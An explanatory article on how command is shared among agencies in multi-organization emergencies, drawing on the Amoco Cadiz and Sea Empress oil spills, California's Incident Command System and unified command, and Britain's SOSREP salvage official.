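# Incident command and unified command in emergencies shared by many organizations

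## Who decides when several organizations share an emergency

Incident command is the part of emergency management that determines who sets the aims, who gives orders to whom and who makes the final decisions. When one organization handles the whole emergency, its ordinary chain of command usually settles these questions. Large emergencies seldom involve only one organization. A forest fire can burn across county, state and federal land in an afternoon, and an oil spill can involve a shipowner, a coast guard and the towns along the shore, each with its own staff and legal duties. Governments have developed several ways of arranging command among these organizations, and the arrangements differ most in what happens when the organizations disagree.

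The tanker Amoco Cadiz lost its steering off Brittany on the morning of 16 March 1978, carrying 223,000 tonnes of crude oil. The captain, a nearby tug and the French state each had some means of keeping it off the rocks, and each had a reason to wait. The captain could accept a tow, but he wanted the owners' consent to the terms and couldn't reach them in Chicago because of the time difference. The Pacific, a German tug about thirteen miles away, offered help at 11:28 under a standard salvage contract, and the captain asked it to wait. A tug that tows before anyone has signed may have trouble collecting its fee. International rules let a coastal country intervene when a ship was in trouble nearby, but according to Resources' *An Oil Spill and Its Aftermath*, this applied only if the ship asked for aid, and the French government knew little of the danger until the tanker was aground.

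The wait for a towing contract probably did not wreck the ship. The tug had a line aboard by 13:31 and was pulling by 14:05, about two hours before the owners agreed to the contract, and a French parliamentary inquiry rejected the popular story that haggling had delayed the tow. Two towing attempts failed. The whole cargo spilled and fouled 360 km of coast, according to *Amoco Cadiz*, a page by Cedre, the French centre for expertise on spills. Still, for most of that day no official ashore had both a clear picture of the danger and the power to overrule the captain and the owners. It is unclear whether such an official could have done any better with one tug.

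### Command and coordination

Authority is the legal right to decide or act on some matter, and jurisdiction is the range over which an organization holds that right. *What is a Unified Command?*, a training page from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, lists the ways jurisdictions divide in a single emergency: by territory, by level of government, by function (firefighting, medical care) and by statute, as when a law makes one agency the manager of a tract of federal land. These divisions cut across each other, so jurisdictions normally overlap, even when the laws are well drafted.

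Command is the right to give orders. *Resources for Senior Officials* (2019), a guide from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for mayors, governors and agency heads, traces this right to a statute, a regulation or a delegation from someone who holds the power. An expert whom everybody at the scene obeys without such authority has influence but not command, and people can stop obeying at any moment.

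Coordination means arranging things by agreement. FEMA's glossary defines it narrowly, as the systematic exchange of information among people who need it. JESIP's *Joint Doctrine* (2024), the shared guidance for the UK's emergency services and the bodies that work with them, also includes agreeing priorities and making joint decisions. Under either definition, a coordinator can ask, persuade and call meetings, but cannot compel anyone.

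Unity of command and unity of effort are often confused. Unity of command means that each person reports to only one supervisor, so that workers don't get conflicting orders. It does not require a single boss at the top. Unity of effort means that organizations work toward the same objectives without a common superior. An emergency response can have both and still lack a tie-breaker, which is a person or rule that settles disagreements among the organizations in command. Nobody will notice this gap while the organizations agree.

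### Four arrangements

The simplest arrangement is a single incident commander, one person with authority over all operations at the incident. The title comes from the Incident Command System (ICS), a standard way of organizing an emergency response that California fire agencies developed in the 1970s. According to the U.S. Forest Service's *Incident Command System (ICS)*, the commander sets the objectives, strategy and immediate priorities, authorizes the plan of action and approves what the press and public are told. This authority comes from a written delegation by the official responsible for the place or the agency, or from standing agency policy. In a sample letter from FEMA, the official hands over "complete management" of the incident and holds the commander accountable for it, on condition that the cost stays in proportion to what is at risk, the team disturbs local services and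 commerce as little as possible, and its tactics stay within a ten-mile radius. The commander's authority also stops where other organizations' chains of command begin. British armed forces who help at a civil emergency always stay under military command, and under the JESIP doctrine their commander may decline a request that seems inappropriate or too dangerous. A single commander therefore fits best where one organization supplies nearly everyone, or where the others have agreed beforehand to place their people fully under that commander.

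The United States uses unified command for incidents that no single organization has the authority or resources to manage alone. The organizations with legal authority over the incident set its objectives jointly, while each keeps its own authority. FEMA's *Unified Command*, a page from one of the agency's courses, says that under this arrangement there is "no single 'Commander.'" Below the joint leadership, the response works much as it would under one commander, with one plan for each operational period and one operations chief who has full authority to carry out its tactics. A firefighter therefore still has one boss, even though a group is in charge at the top. The group is supposed to be small. Under the criteria in *What is a Unified Command?*, a member organization needs a legal responsibility for the incident, a stake in the affected area, charge of some major part of the work and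 the resources to take part. Its representative must be able to serve round the clock, commit staff and spend money.

A unified command decides mostly by consensus, although the same page says it is not "decision by committee", because its members are there to command and time is short. When they can't agree, the others normally defer to the agency with primary jurisdiction over the issue. If that doesn't work, they can turn to the Regional Response Team, a standing panel of federal and state agencies for oil and chemical spills, which offers a forum and helps them resolve the dispute. *A Challenge of Unified Command*, in the trade magazine *Fire Engineering*, says that without agreement each commander can make the key decisions about his own area. At an incident with a shooting, for example, the sheriff decides how to deal with the shooting.

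These rules of deference work when a dispute lies wholly inside one member's field, but they are much weaker where two fields meet. Suppose the police want a burning building left alone because a gunman may be inside, and the fire chief wants crews in before the fire reaches the house next door. The police can treat the issue as the gunman and the fire chief can treat it as the fire, so each agency has primary jurisdiction over the issue as it sees it. The Regional Response Team can help them talk, but on this account it cannot impose an answer. Some laws fill the gap by placing one official above the group, as US oil spill law does with its federal on-scene coordinator, but the basic design of unified command does not include such an official.

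Participants may also not know how the system works. US federal agencies must use it. The Department of the Interior's *Emergency Management Policy Bulletin 2026-01* cites a statute and a presidential directive that require the department to follow the National Incident Management System, the national framework built around ICS. But Good, an officer in California's state fire department, wrote in *Examining the utility of ICS* that the department often shares command with organizations "unfamiliar and apparently uncomfortable" with ICS. In a survey Good ran in 2012, about 94% of 118 respondents said their organizations had adopted the national system, but fewer than 70% said their organizations complied with its requirements. Good warned that the sample was small and self-selected. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents came from the fire service, the profession that invented ICS, so the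 gap is probably wider elsewhere.

A lead agency is a body that law or policy names in advance to direct or coordinate a given kind of emergency. In Britain the lead mostly coordinates rather than directs. Under JESIP's guidance, one organization generally needs to take the lead role. National guidance determines which one for some types of incident; otherwise the responders agree on a lead based on the phase of the incident and the specialist skills it requires, and they record the choice and any later change. The lead organization chairs the meetings and decides how often they happen. At the senior level, the organizations meet as a Strategic Co-ordinating Group, which the police usually chair if there is an immediate threat to life, a possible crime or terrorist attack, or serious public disorder. The group takes overall responsibility for managing the incident, but it has no collective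 power to issue executive orders to its members. Each organization turns the agreed strategy into commands for its own people.

That arrangement respects everyone's legal position but depends heavily on goodwill. The doctrine offers a partial tie-breaker, saying that in some circumstances responders may need to follow one agency's commander because of the particular risks and that commander's knowledge and experience. But it does not specify which circumstances, or who decides that they have arisen. Its drafters were clearly worried about deadlock, since they warned in large type that failing to decide, and so doing nothing, can lead to deaths.

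The remaining arrangement is an independent official with intervention power, meaning the legal power to order a private owner to act, or to act in the owner's place. Britain has had such an official for ships in distress since 1999. The official is independent of both the ship's owner and the agencies that run the rescue, and handles a few decisions that an owner might delay because of the expense, such as accepting a tow or moving a leaking ship into shelter. If France had had such an official in 1978, with ships required to report trouble and no need to wait for a request for aid, somebody could at least have ordered the Amoco Cadiz to take the tow at 11:28. But the power is narrow. It applies to the ship's owner, and does little to settle a dispute between, say, the coast guard and a port authority over where the ship should go, unless the law extends it to ports. It also depends heavily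 on one person's judgment, and on that person learning of the trouble in time.

Only some of these arrangements name one decision-maker. A single incident commander is one by definition, and an independent official is one for a limited set of decisions. A lead agency may or may not have the right to overrule the other organizations. A unified command in its pure form has no single decision-maker.

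The labels are a poor guide to what will happen on the day, because governments combine the arrangements and use the same words for different powers. Four questions cut through most of this:

- Who is the named decision-maker, if there is one?
- What legal instrument gives that person the power: a statute, a regulation, a contract, a letter of delegation?
- What can that person order, and whom?
- What happens when the parties disagree?

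Emergency plans tend to name people and cite laws clearly but are much vaguer about the rest. In 1978, France could have cited an international rule that gave it a right to intervene, but the rule did not allow it to order anything before the ship's captain asked for help.

### Why firms complicate matters

Most of these arrangements developed among public bodies, which have jurisdictions and can delegate authority to one another. A private firm usually has no jurisdiction over an emergency, but it often has nearly everything else the response needs. Fire Engineering's article notes that at a train derailment the railway owns the equipment, but its representatives have a say only on technical questions about railway operations. A fire chief can clear the surrounding streets on his own authority, but he usually needs the railway's help to move the tank cars, because the cranes, the crews and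 the people who know how to use them around a damaged track mostly come from the railway or its contractors.

A firm that will have to pay for the damage has strong views about how the work should go. Under US law on oil spills, the responsible party, meaning the owner or operator that must pay for the clean-up, may have its own incident commander in the unified command, next to the federal and state coordinators and the local commander. This gives the command someone who can commit the firm's ships, specialists and money on the spot. The captain of the Amoco Cadiz had no such person while he was trying to reach Chicago. But the firm may prefer a cheaper method or want the accident to look smaller than it is, and the officials beside it may go along because they have no equipment of their own. Liability can also make officials cautious, and they may be tempted to leave a risky order to the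 owner because whoever gives it may have to answer for the result.

Knowledge may be the hardest of a company's assets to bring under anyone's command. After a freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, the people in charge feared that a chemical reaction would blow up tank cars of vinyl chloride, so they chose to blow the cars open and burn the contents. The head of the National Transportation Safety Board later told Congress that its investigation had found the operation unnecessary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rail company botched decision to blow open vinyl chloride cars in Ohio* (2024). Experts from OxyVinyls, the company that made the chemical, testified that they had been certain the reaction was not happening. The governor, first responders and hazardous materials experts who made the decision have replied that, on the information they had that day,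 an explosion seemed probably imminent and the burn was the best option, even with the risk of releasing dioxins, which cause cancer. Both accounts can be true, in which case the people with the power to decide did not have, or did not trust, what the manufacturer's chemists knew. A clearer chain of command would then have helped only if it had also included those chemists in the decision.

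## California's wildfires and the Incident Command System

The Incident Command System grew out of the wildfires that burned in southern California between 22 September and 4 October 1970. Hot, dry winds drove 17 major fires across half a million acres. The fires killed 16 people and destroyed nearly 700 buildings, according to *FIRESCOPE* (Chase, 1980), a technical report by a Forest Service researcher who helped run the program that designed the system. Wildfire Today (2019), a news site, reports 773 fires of all sizes and 722 lost homes.

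Chase thought that the federal, state and local fire services had cooperated well but lacked the practical means to coordinate. No agency had current information on all the fires, so nobody could judge which one most needed the next free crew, and each agency sent out its own requests for help. Engines going north to one fire passed engines going south to another, according to EMSI's *History of ICS*, an informal history by a firm that teaches the system, and several agencies set up separate command posts and camps at the same fire. On the fire lines, crews from different departments used different terms and procedures, and they had trouble reaching each other because of too much radio traffic on too many frequencies. According to *History of ICS* (1994), the background text of a national training curriculum, too many people reported to one supervisor and lines of authority were unclear.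 The U.S. Forest Service thinks the worst problem was probably that objectives were vague or missing.

Some of these failures happened within a single fire and others among fires. The program that followed addressed the first kind with ICS, which was for the scene of a fire, and the second with the Multiagency Coordination System (MACS), which was for sharing crews and equipment across the region.

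### How a mapping project became a command system

A House appropriations subcommittee recommended $900,000 for research on fire command and control at laboratories in Riverside, California, and Fort Collins, Colorado. It wanted the Riverside researchers to concentrate on detecting and mapping fires from the air and sending the results straight to command centers. Forest Service researchers and the main southern California fire agencies then studied the problem together. They soon concluded that the agencies needed better maps and a common way to plan with them. The resulting program was named FIRESCOPE (Firefighting Resources of Southern California Organized for Potential Emergencies). Its partners were the Forest Service, two state agencies and the fire departments of Los Angeles City and of Los Angeles, Ventura and Santa Barbara counties.

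The designers built on the Large Fire Organization, a scheme that returning veterans had devised and wildland firefighters had used since shortly after the Second World War. Under that scheme, a fire boss supervised a line boss and a plans chief. FIRESCOPE kept much of the planning side and added functions that the old scheme had handled poorly, such as logistics and tracking crews. According to *History of ICS*, the new system had to suit incidents of any size, work for routine calls as well as disasters, let strangers from different agencies form one organization quickly, and be cheap enough to use. Chase thought everyday use was central to success. Firefighters who learned one system for their own department and another for large fires would have to switch between them just as a fire was getting out of hand.

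Managers first tried the Incident Command System (ICS) on a large scale in 1978, on the Pacoima fire in the Angeles National Forest, after some hurried on-site training. Many responders did not know the system, their agencies had not built it into daily work, and some tried to run the old and new systems side by side. After a few days the managers went back to the Large Fire Organization, according to EMSI. The agencies still persisted with ICS. The Los Angeles City Fire Department adopted it that year for all its calls, and the heads of the partner agencies signed a commitment to implement it. Two years later they decided to send qualified ICS advisers to every potentially critical incident, according to FIRESCOPE's *A Record of Significant Decisions* (1981). By 1981 the major fire agencies of southern California were using ICS widely, and the Forest Service planned to use it service-wide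 by 1985, according to FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a presidential directive led to its adoption as the national standard.

Chase wrote that the agencies had formally agreed to the basic concepts, but that consensus on the rest "remained an elusive goal". A preliminary estimate in 1974 put the potential savings at more than 15% of total yearly fire protection costs and fire losses. This forecast covered the full design, including the mapping aircraft, the computers and the regional coordination center, so it gives little indication of what the command structure could achieve by itself.

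### From one engine to a large fire

FEMA has the organization with primary responsibility designate the person who will establish command at the scene. In the fire service, this is ordinarily the officer on the first engine to arrive. That officer performs every function at once, choosing the objective, directing the hoses, watching for danger and asking for more help. Even a fire in a dumpster should have an action plan, according to FEMA's *NIMS ICS All-Hazards Incident Commander Course* (2019), although the officer may keep it in his or her head.

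The organization then grows only as the work does. The commander keeps any function he has not delegated, so someone is always responsible for functions such as safety. FEMA's course suggests that if one area takes so much of the commander's time that he loses sight of the rest, he should appoint someone to run it.

When a fire grows large, someone with more experience soon takes over from the first commander. The outgoing commander briefs the successor on what they need to know to continue safely, and everyone at the incident must be told of the change. If a senior officer arrives and starts giving orders without a briefing or an announcement, crews have two people who both seem to be in charge. The incoming commander may also bring a ready-made team, called an incident management team, whose members have already qualified for the main posts.

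Three officers normally help the commander directly. The public information officer deals with the press. The safety officer looks for hazards and can stop an unsafe act without first asking the commander. The liaison officer is the contact for organizations that send help but do not share command. Each of those organizations appoints a representative, who must have the power to decide how its people take part.

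The rest of the work falls to four sections, each under one chief:

- Operations carries out the tactics. Most of the people at an incident work here.
- Planning collects information, keeps track of crews and equipment, and puts the action plan together.
- Logistics supplies food, fuel, radios, medical care for responders and nearly everything else. FEMA's course advises its chief to think at least 36 hours ahead of operations.
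- Finance and administration records hours and costs, handles claims, and asks whether there is a cheaper way to do the same thing.

An incident that may involve a crime can also have an intelligence and investigation function, which the commander places wherever they think best. A section chief can come from any agency, so a county officer may direct federal crews. Anyone on the general staff can exchange information with anyone else in the organization, but orders have to go down the chain of command.

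### The arithmetic of supervision

In 1970, supervisors had too many people reporting to them. FEMA's *NIMS Management Characteristics* recommends a span of control of about five subordinates per supervisor as a guideline, but the right number depends on the task, the hazards and how far apart people are working.

If each supervisor has *s* subordinates, the *n*th level below the commander has *sⁿ* people. With five subordinates each, the first four levels have 5, 25, 125 and 625 people. An incident with 625 responders therefore needs three levels of supervisors between the commander and the responders. Those levels contain 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 people. Including the commander, there are 156 supervisors, or about one for every four responders.

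A wider span of control reduces the number of levels an organization needs. With ten subordinates per supervisor, three levels are enough, because 10³ is 1,000. With three, the organization needs six levels, because 3⁵ is only 243 and 3⁶ is 729. Orders travel faster through fewer levels, but each supervisor knows less about what each subordinate is doing, which can be dangerous on a fire line.

Real organizations are less regular than this. A commander with three staff officers and four section chiefs has seven direct subordinates, so a fully staffed ICS exceeds the guideline at the top. Most responders also belong to operations. If all 625 worked in the field under one operations chief, the chief's post would add a level. The chief would direct five branch directors, who would direct 25 supervisors of divisions (stretches of the fire line), who would direct 125 team leaders. The responders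 would be on the fifth level below the commander.

If every supervisor took ten minutes to pass on an order, an order from the commander would take 50 minutes to reach the crews, and it might change on the way. A commander can't run a large fire through a stream of separate orders, so ICS relies on a plan that everyone gets at the start of a shift.

### The planning cycle

That document is the incident action plan. Trainers draw the steps for producing it as a letter P. The leg stands for the first hours, when the commander works out what is happening and gives a quick spoken plan. Responders go through the leg once, then repeat the steps in the loop every operational period.

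Each planning cycle starts with the commander, who sets or revises the objectives and discusses them with the staff. The operations chief works out tactics to meet them and presents these at a tactics meeting, where the logistics chief and the safety officer can raise problems. The staff then determine what support the tactics require. At the planning meeting, the section chiefs say whether they can support the whole plan. The planning section then writes up the plan, the commander approves it, and supervisors receive it at a briefing just before the new shift goes out.

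Most wildfires have two twelve-hour periods, starting at 06:00 and 18:00, according to *Unified Command at Wildfires* by Terwilliger, a California fire chief who had also worked on teams that manage large fires. Terwilliger puts the planning meeting for the night shift at about 10:00 and the meeting for the next day at about 20:00. The night plan is therefore about eight hours old when crews start to use it and 20 hours old when they finish. The day plan is about ten hours old at the start and 22 at the end.

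A fast fire can make a plan that old useless. ICS therefore lets the operations chief make urgent tactical changes during the shift, as long as the commander, the safety officer and the logistics chief are told. FEMA also tells staff not to delay a planning meeting in order to get better information. Waiting would do more harm than good, because 625 people need to know where to go at six o'clock even if the information is incomplete.

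### The landowner's letter

The commander usually does not own the land that is burning. On a national forest, the line officer, the Forest Service official responsible for it, uses a letter of delegation to give the commander authority to fight the fire. Many agencies won't let a commander start without such a letter. In the sample letter from FEMA described earlier, the safety of responders and the public comes first, then stabilizing the incident, then protecting property and the environment. The official can add policy during the incident and must check that the commander is acting responsibly, but the letter leaves objectives, strategy and tactics to the management team, within the limits it sets.

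Terwilliger explains why the content of such a letter matters to the neighbors. The Forest Service uses fire as one of its tools for managing land, and its line officer may be willing to let a fire burn up to a distant ridge if that is cheaper, safer or benefits the forest. When Terwilliger wrote, the line officer and the commander also reviewed an analysis of strategy and expected cost every day. None of this takes account of what a town beyond the ridge wants, because the line officer has no authority over the town.

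FEMA also advises the official to start a personal log at once and record the information available at each decision. If somebody sues later, the log can show what the official knew at the time.

### Sharing command without merging authority

Unified command is meant for emergencies that involve neighboring jurisdictions. Its detailed rules come from the National Incident Management System (NIMS), whose third edition dates from 2017.

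Most of the trouble with unified command starts with deciding who belongs in it, because sending help does not entitle an organization to a place. In Terwilliger's view, a fire chief who comes from the next town to help run a fire is at best a deputy or an agency representative, and the result is not a unified command. A single city may need one, though. After a serious crash on its main street, the police are responsible for the road and the fire department for the rescue, so both belong in command even though they answer to the same city manager. *Command and Management Under NIMS*, an older federal training text, gives the example of a chemical spill that contaminates a reservoir, where the fire department, the water authority and the local environmental authority may all take part.

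People tend to think they qualify for a place in command. After a railroad chemical spill into the Sacramento River in 1991, Terwilliger's team gathered everyone concerned in one room and asked who thought they should be in charge. More than 60 people raised their hands. The team then asked who had responsibility for the incident, and the command was cut to five people: representatives of the sheriff's office, the state's fish and game department, the state's water quality agency and the federal Environmental Protection Agency, and the team's own commander. The others became agency representatives under a liaison officer, and many later worked as technical specialists.

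The members of a unified command work from one command post. They have to agree on objectives, a plan and a chief for each section. FEMA now wants only one chief per section, with deputies from the other agencies if that helps. This is stricter than the original design as Chase described it, in which agencies could, where appropriate, each assign a person to the same post. The choice of operations chief matters most, because that person will direct every member's crews.

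Members of a unified command keep their separate legal powers, and each needs a delegation from its own agency's executive. FEMA says that a unified command can allocate resources "regardless of ownership or location", but since every member also keeps authority over its own resources, this can only mean that the owners have agreed to share them. A county whose engines the plan sends to federal land can presumably still recall them, though doing so would disrupt the plan and probably damage the county's relationship with the other agencies.

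FEMA's national doctrine tells a unified command to establish procedures for making joint decisions and recording them, but it does not prescribe a procedure or name anyone to break a deadlock. This follows from the design of unified command, because a tie-breaker would have to compromise some agency's legal authority, and FEMA lists among the advantages of unified command that no agency's authority will be "compromised or neglected". The members' superiors can discuss a dispute, but they may not settle it, because a Forest Service line officer and a county board have no common boss who could give both an order.

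Deadlock is less likely than this suggests, for two reasons. First, the planning cycle sets a deadline. Commanders who can't agree by the planning meeting will have no new plan to give the next shift, and most people would rather compromise than explain that to the crews. Second, the usual fallback, in which each commander decides for his own area, suits wildfires because authority over them is mostly divided by geography. It still works badly when one commander wants to burn off the brush ahead of the fire and the smoke or flames may cross into another's area.

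### A fire that crosses a boundary

Suppose a fire starts in a national forest, several miles from county land. The Forest Service has jurisdiction, and its line officer delegates authority to an incident commander. The county sends two engines to help. At this point the county does not share command. The Forest Service alone sets the objectives, and the county's representative works with the liaison officer on matters such as crew changes, union rules and repayment.

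The next morning, the fire is forecast to reach the county line at midnight. The federal commander now has a duty to invite the county into a unified command, and in Terwilliger's view the county fire chief has an equal duty to ask. The chief has less time than it seems, because the plan for the night shift takes shape at the 10:00 a.m. meeting, fourteen hours before the fire is due, and its objectives are set even earlier. If he waits until he can see the flames, crews will already be carrying out a plan for his land that he had no part in making.

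The county then has three choices. Its chief can join the command and bring the county's objectives, such as stopping the fire before it reaches a group of houses. The county can instead delegate its authority to the federal commander, who then fights the fire on both sides under two sets of instructions. Or the county can fight its part of the fire separately. Terwilliger calls this a poison, because crews who don't know each other's positions are in danger and the two organizations will duplicate work. If the county does nothing, he warns, it has in effect given its authority to the federal commander and will have to accept the result.

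Terwilliger had seen local chiefs let themselves be pushed aside in this way all over the United States. He ran a local fire district himself, so he is not a neutral witness, but he also describes a mistake of his own. In the summer of 2002 he was commanding the response to a fire that burned from federal land into a local fire district and threatened many homes. Someone from the district said he was worried about the plans for protecting the homes, but only after a morning planning meeting. Terwilliger had neglected to invite the district's chief, and the chief had not asked to come.

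If the county joins the unified command, the planners draw the fire's divisions so that their edges follow the county line. The operations chief can then direct the whole fire while the finance section sees which crews worked for whom. The two governments sign an agreement to divide the cost, either by charging each for the resources assigned to its own divisions or by splitting the total according to each one's share of the acres burned.

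The choice between charging by acreage and charging by division can matter more than the size of the bill. Suppose a fire burns 10,000 acres, 1,000 of them in the county, and costs $8 million. Under the acreage method the county pays 10%, or $800,000. If the county's part was open pasture, where crews stopped the fire for $200,000, the county pays four times what the work there cost. Terwilliger had this danger in mind when he recommended charging by division. But if the county's part was full of houses, and protecting them took $3 million in engines and aircraft, the acreage method saves the county $2.2 million at federal expense. Charging by division also gives both commanders a small incentive to prefer that air tankers make their drops on the other side of the line. It is better for the agencies to agree on a method before they know which of them it will favor.

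Common terms matter here too. In ICS, a tanker is an aircraft, and a truck that carries water is a water tender. A county officer who asks for a tanker, expecting a truck, may commit the county to paying for one of the most expensive resources used on the fire.

### Rationing crews among fires

Neither a single nor a unified command at one fire can decide whether another fire needs the next crew more. This was the other half of the problem in 1970, and FIRESCOPE created the Multi-Agency Coordination System (MACS) to address it. MACS has no commander. When agencies need more help than neighboring departments already send under standing agreements, they ask a coordination center away from any fire. The center's staff know what each agency has already committed, so they can find the nearest free crew. When requests exceed supply, the center helps the agencies set priorities. In a major emergency,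 the agencies' senior commanders are expected to come to the center and set priorities in person. Such a meeting is now called a multiagency coordination group.

Suppose eight air tankers are free and the commanders of three fires request six, four and four. Each request may be reasonable, but they total fourteen. The group compares what each fire threatens, how fast it is likely to spread and how far the work on it has progressed, and might assign five, three and none. It leaves the third commander to decide how to change his tactics and the next action plan to manage without aircraft.

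The group has no independent operational authority. Chase describes MACS as an extension of the agencies' own command and dispatch functions, with each agency keeping its powers. An agency that disliked the ranking could therefore keep its tankers. The arrangement depends on each agency expecting to need help next time. Vice President Mondale saw the center at work during the 1980 fire season, and five Army colonels visited afterward. Robert Irwin, the program's manager, told Stambler and Barbera (2011), for *Engineering the Incident Command and Multiagency Coordination Systems*, that each colonel had taken him aside to ask who was really in charge, and he could only point to a process and a series of forms.

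Chase designed the center to handle five major fires at once and warned that two or three catastrophic ones could overwhelm it. A repeat of 1970 might well have done so. The agencies agreed to split the center's running costs by acreage, so the Forest Service, which administered a quarter of the region, would pay 25% and the state 75%. Federal budget cuts then halted much of the development in 1982. EMSI reports that the Forest Service estimated ICS was nearly 90% complete by then and MACS only 40%. ICS spread across the country within a few years, while MACS, the system for choosing among fires, stayed largely in California until NIMS adopted it in 2004.

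## The Sea Empress and Britain's single official for ships in distress

On the evening of 15 February 1996, the tanker Sea Empress was carrying about 131,000 tonnes of crude oil to a Texaco refinery when it struck rocks at the entrance to Milford Haven, a port in southwest Wales. The pilot had failed to keep it in the deepest part of the channel. By the time tugs got it to a jetty six days later, 71,800 tonnes of oil had spilled into the sea.

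Only about 2,500 tonnes of that loss came from the first grounding, according to the *Part IV Conclusion* of the 1997 report by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB). The ship lost almost nothing more until it ran aground again nearly two days later. The remaining 69,300 tonnes, more than 96% of the total, escaped after that, while experienced salvors were at work and officials from several bodies were watching them.

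### Six days at Milford Haven

Within three hours of the grounding, the ship's managers, Acomarit, accepted help from a consortium that included the Dutch salvage company Smit Tak and the operator of the harbor's tugs. The salvage master ran the work on board. Ashore, the harbor master of the Milford Haven Port Authority believed he was in charge until the government formally took over. The government's Marine Pollution Control Unit, which could use the transport secretary's legal powers, seemed largely to agree with him. But it also approved the salvors' plans, chaired meetings and put its own advisers on the ship. Its senior commander spent most of the week in Southampton, on England's south coast.

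These people and the cargo owners formed a team in one room at the coastguard station. The room filled as others with a legitimate interest arrived, and nobody took minutes before Saturday night, according to MAIB's *Part III Analysis of Incident (Salvage Operation)*.

The most harmful gap in their information may have concerned the ship's draft, the depth of water it needed to float. Flooding had increased this to 23.5 meters. The salvors understood that they had to reduce it to 18.3 meters before they could take the ship farther into the port, where they could have pumped out the oil in shelter. On Friday evening they calculated that pressurizing the ballast tanks could reduce it to about 19.2 meters, close enough to the limit to ask whether the limit could be relaxed. Nobody gave the 19.2-meter estimate to the harbor master or to Acomarit, and the salvors seem to have treated the limit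 as absolute. MAIB concluded that they could have reduced the draft enough to reach a jetty on Saturday, at the risk of spilling some more oil.

Instead, the salvors turned the ship to face a coming gale. That evening the tide swept it aground, and the ship lost its anchors. Pilots had already had trouble holding the ship on Friday night, but nobody debriefed them when they came ashore. MAIB judged that poor understanding of the tidal currents was the main reason the accident became a disaster.

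Communication was no better on Monday. A government adviser on the drifting ship asked for permission to take it out to sea. The harbor master thought a pilot was on board, and the commander in Southampton thought the request came from the salvage master. They gave conditional permission, which the people on the ship understood as a refusal. Meanwhile, the master of a powerful Chinese tug kept questioning his instructions. People ashore thought the problem was language and sent for an interpreter from a local Chinese restaurant, but the master was questioning the instructions because he disagreed about how to handle his vessel.

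By Tuesday the salvors were changing their plans faster than the officials could approve them, twice in the middle of a meeting. That evening a senior government representative told the salvors to consider every solution, whatever the cost. Nobody was sure whether this amounted to a formal intervention. The salvors refloated the ship the next day.

### Powers that nobody used

According to MAIB, the Merchant Shipping Act 1995 allowed the transport secretary to give orders to a ship's owner, master or salvors if there had been an accident, large-scale pollution was possible and the need was urgent. This contradicts HM Coastguard's *Marking 30 years since the Sea Empress oil spill*, which attributes much of the damage to the lack of any body with statutory authority to direct or overrule salvage decisions on environmental grounds. Officials had a broadly worded notice of intervention ready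 throughout the incident. They had no power to give orders to the harbor authority or the pilots, although the secretary could overrule a harbor master's direction to a ship.

MAIB thought the officials were right not to use the notice. Parliament had meant the power for owners who refused a tow or hired nobody competent, and the government's advisers knew less about large commercial salvage than Smit Tak did. MAIB also thought there was a realistic possibility that the salvage team would have walked off the job if officials had taken over. But the officials at Milford Haven had a good deal of influence over the salvage without formal responsibility for any of it. MAIB suggested that the government should be able to intervene in general terms at the start of such an incident, so that its representatives would work beside the salvors and take responsibility for their influence.

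Some of the criticism at the time was about the decision not to take the ship back out to sea. Ten days after the grounding, The Independent reported a claim that pilots had recommended doing so three times and that the people running the salvage had overruled them. MAIB found that the decision was correct, because the ship was unseaworthy, a gale was coming and going to sea would have endangered everyone on board. A clear leader who followed the pilots' advice might have made things worse.

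### Lord Donaldson's answer

MAIB recommended a small command team with a clear leader, on duty around the clock. It thought the leader should probably be the person with the greatest legal authority. This is close to the unified command that American fire agencies use, but with a leader.

The government also asked Lord Donaldson, a retired senior judge, to review salvage and state intervention. His report, published on 15 March 1999, made 26 recommendations, according to Hansard (1999), the record of Parliament. The most important was that one person should have the final say. Campaigners had already asked for this. A conservation director quoted in The Independent's *Bungle made tanker accident a disaster* wanted Britain to copy France, where one controller took charge in a disaster.

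Milford Haven Port Authority's *Sea Empress* lists the lack of a single decisive authority in the early stages among the most significant failings the disaster exposed. Donaldson argued against leaving decisions to a group partly on grounds of responsibility. When an official has the power to stop a salvage plan, he wrote, doing nothing "tacitly involves positive approval of, and responsibility for, the existing plan". On that view the government had been approving the salvors' plans at Milford Haven all week. But the approval came from a shifting group of people with different aims, so no one person had to decide whether the plan was good enough or what to do if it failed.

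A committee is also slow, which matters more at sea than in most emergencies. At Milford Haven, the tide turned every few hours and could do so before a meeting finished.

The government accepted all 26 recommendations, according to The Independent's *Lord Donaldson of Lymington*. On 4 October 1999 it appointed Robin Middleton as the first Secretary of State's Representative for Maritime Salvage and Intervention, or SOSREP.

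### What the SOSREP can order

The Maritime and Coastguard Agency employs the SOSREP. When using the transport secretary's powers, however, the SOSREP acts for the Crown and not for a government department, as the law firm Ashfords explains in *Secretary of State's power to give safety directions* (2025). Those powers now come from Schedule 3A of the Merchant Shipping Act 1995. After an accident that creates a risk to safety or a risk of pollution by a hazardous substance, the SOSREP can issue a safety direction, a binding order to take any kind of action, including destroying the ship. According to the UK Government's *UK Powers of Intervention*, the power covers safety risks up to 12 nautical miles from the coast and pollution risks up to 200 miles, or to the boundary with another country's waters.

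The law now also lets the SOSREP command people whom ministers could not command in 1996. The SOSREP can override a harbor master who wants a damaged ship to leave, and can give orders to people in charge of coastal land. The only harbor masters exempt are those who run naval dockyard ports, though the SOSREP can still direct the ship there.

In most incidents the SOSREP never issues an order. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *The United Kingdom National Contingency Plan for Responding to Marine Pollution Incidents* (2024) sets out a gradual approach, in which the SOSREP first checks whether the salvor has the experience, people and equipment for the job. If the owner has not hired a salvor, the SOSREP can warn that intervention will follow unless the owner does so quickly. Competent salvors then carry on with the SOSREP's agreement. Silence counts as agreement, a point on which the plan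 cites Donaldson. The SOSREP must also consider what to do if the salvage plan fails.

The authority is deep but narrow. Britain divides a shipping emergency into four parts, each with its own lead:

- HM Coastguard manages search and rescue.
- The SOSREP oversees salvage and stopping the leak at its source.
- The Maritime and Coastguard Agency oversees the clean-up at sea.
- Local authorities or landowners deal with the shore, except in Northern Ireland, where the environment agency does.

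The agency calls this a parallel command structure, and no single body makes the strategic decisions for all four parts. An earlier edition of the plan, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *The National Contingency Plan* (2014), allowed the SOSREP to use the intervention powers if the priorities of the teams at sea and on land conflicted. This gave the SOSREP some power to settle such conflicts, though the agency thought them unlikely.

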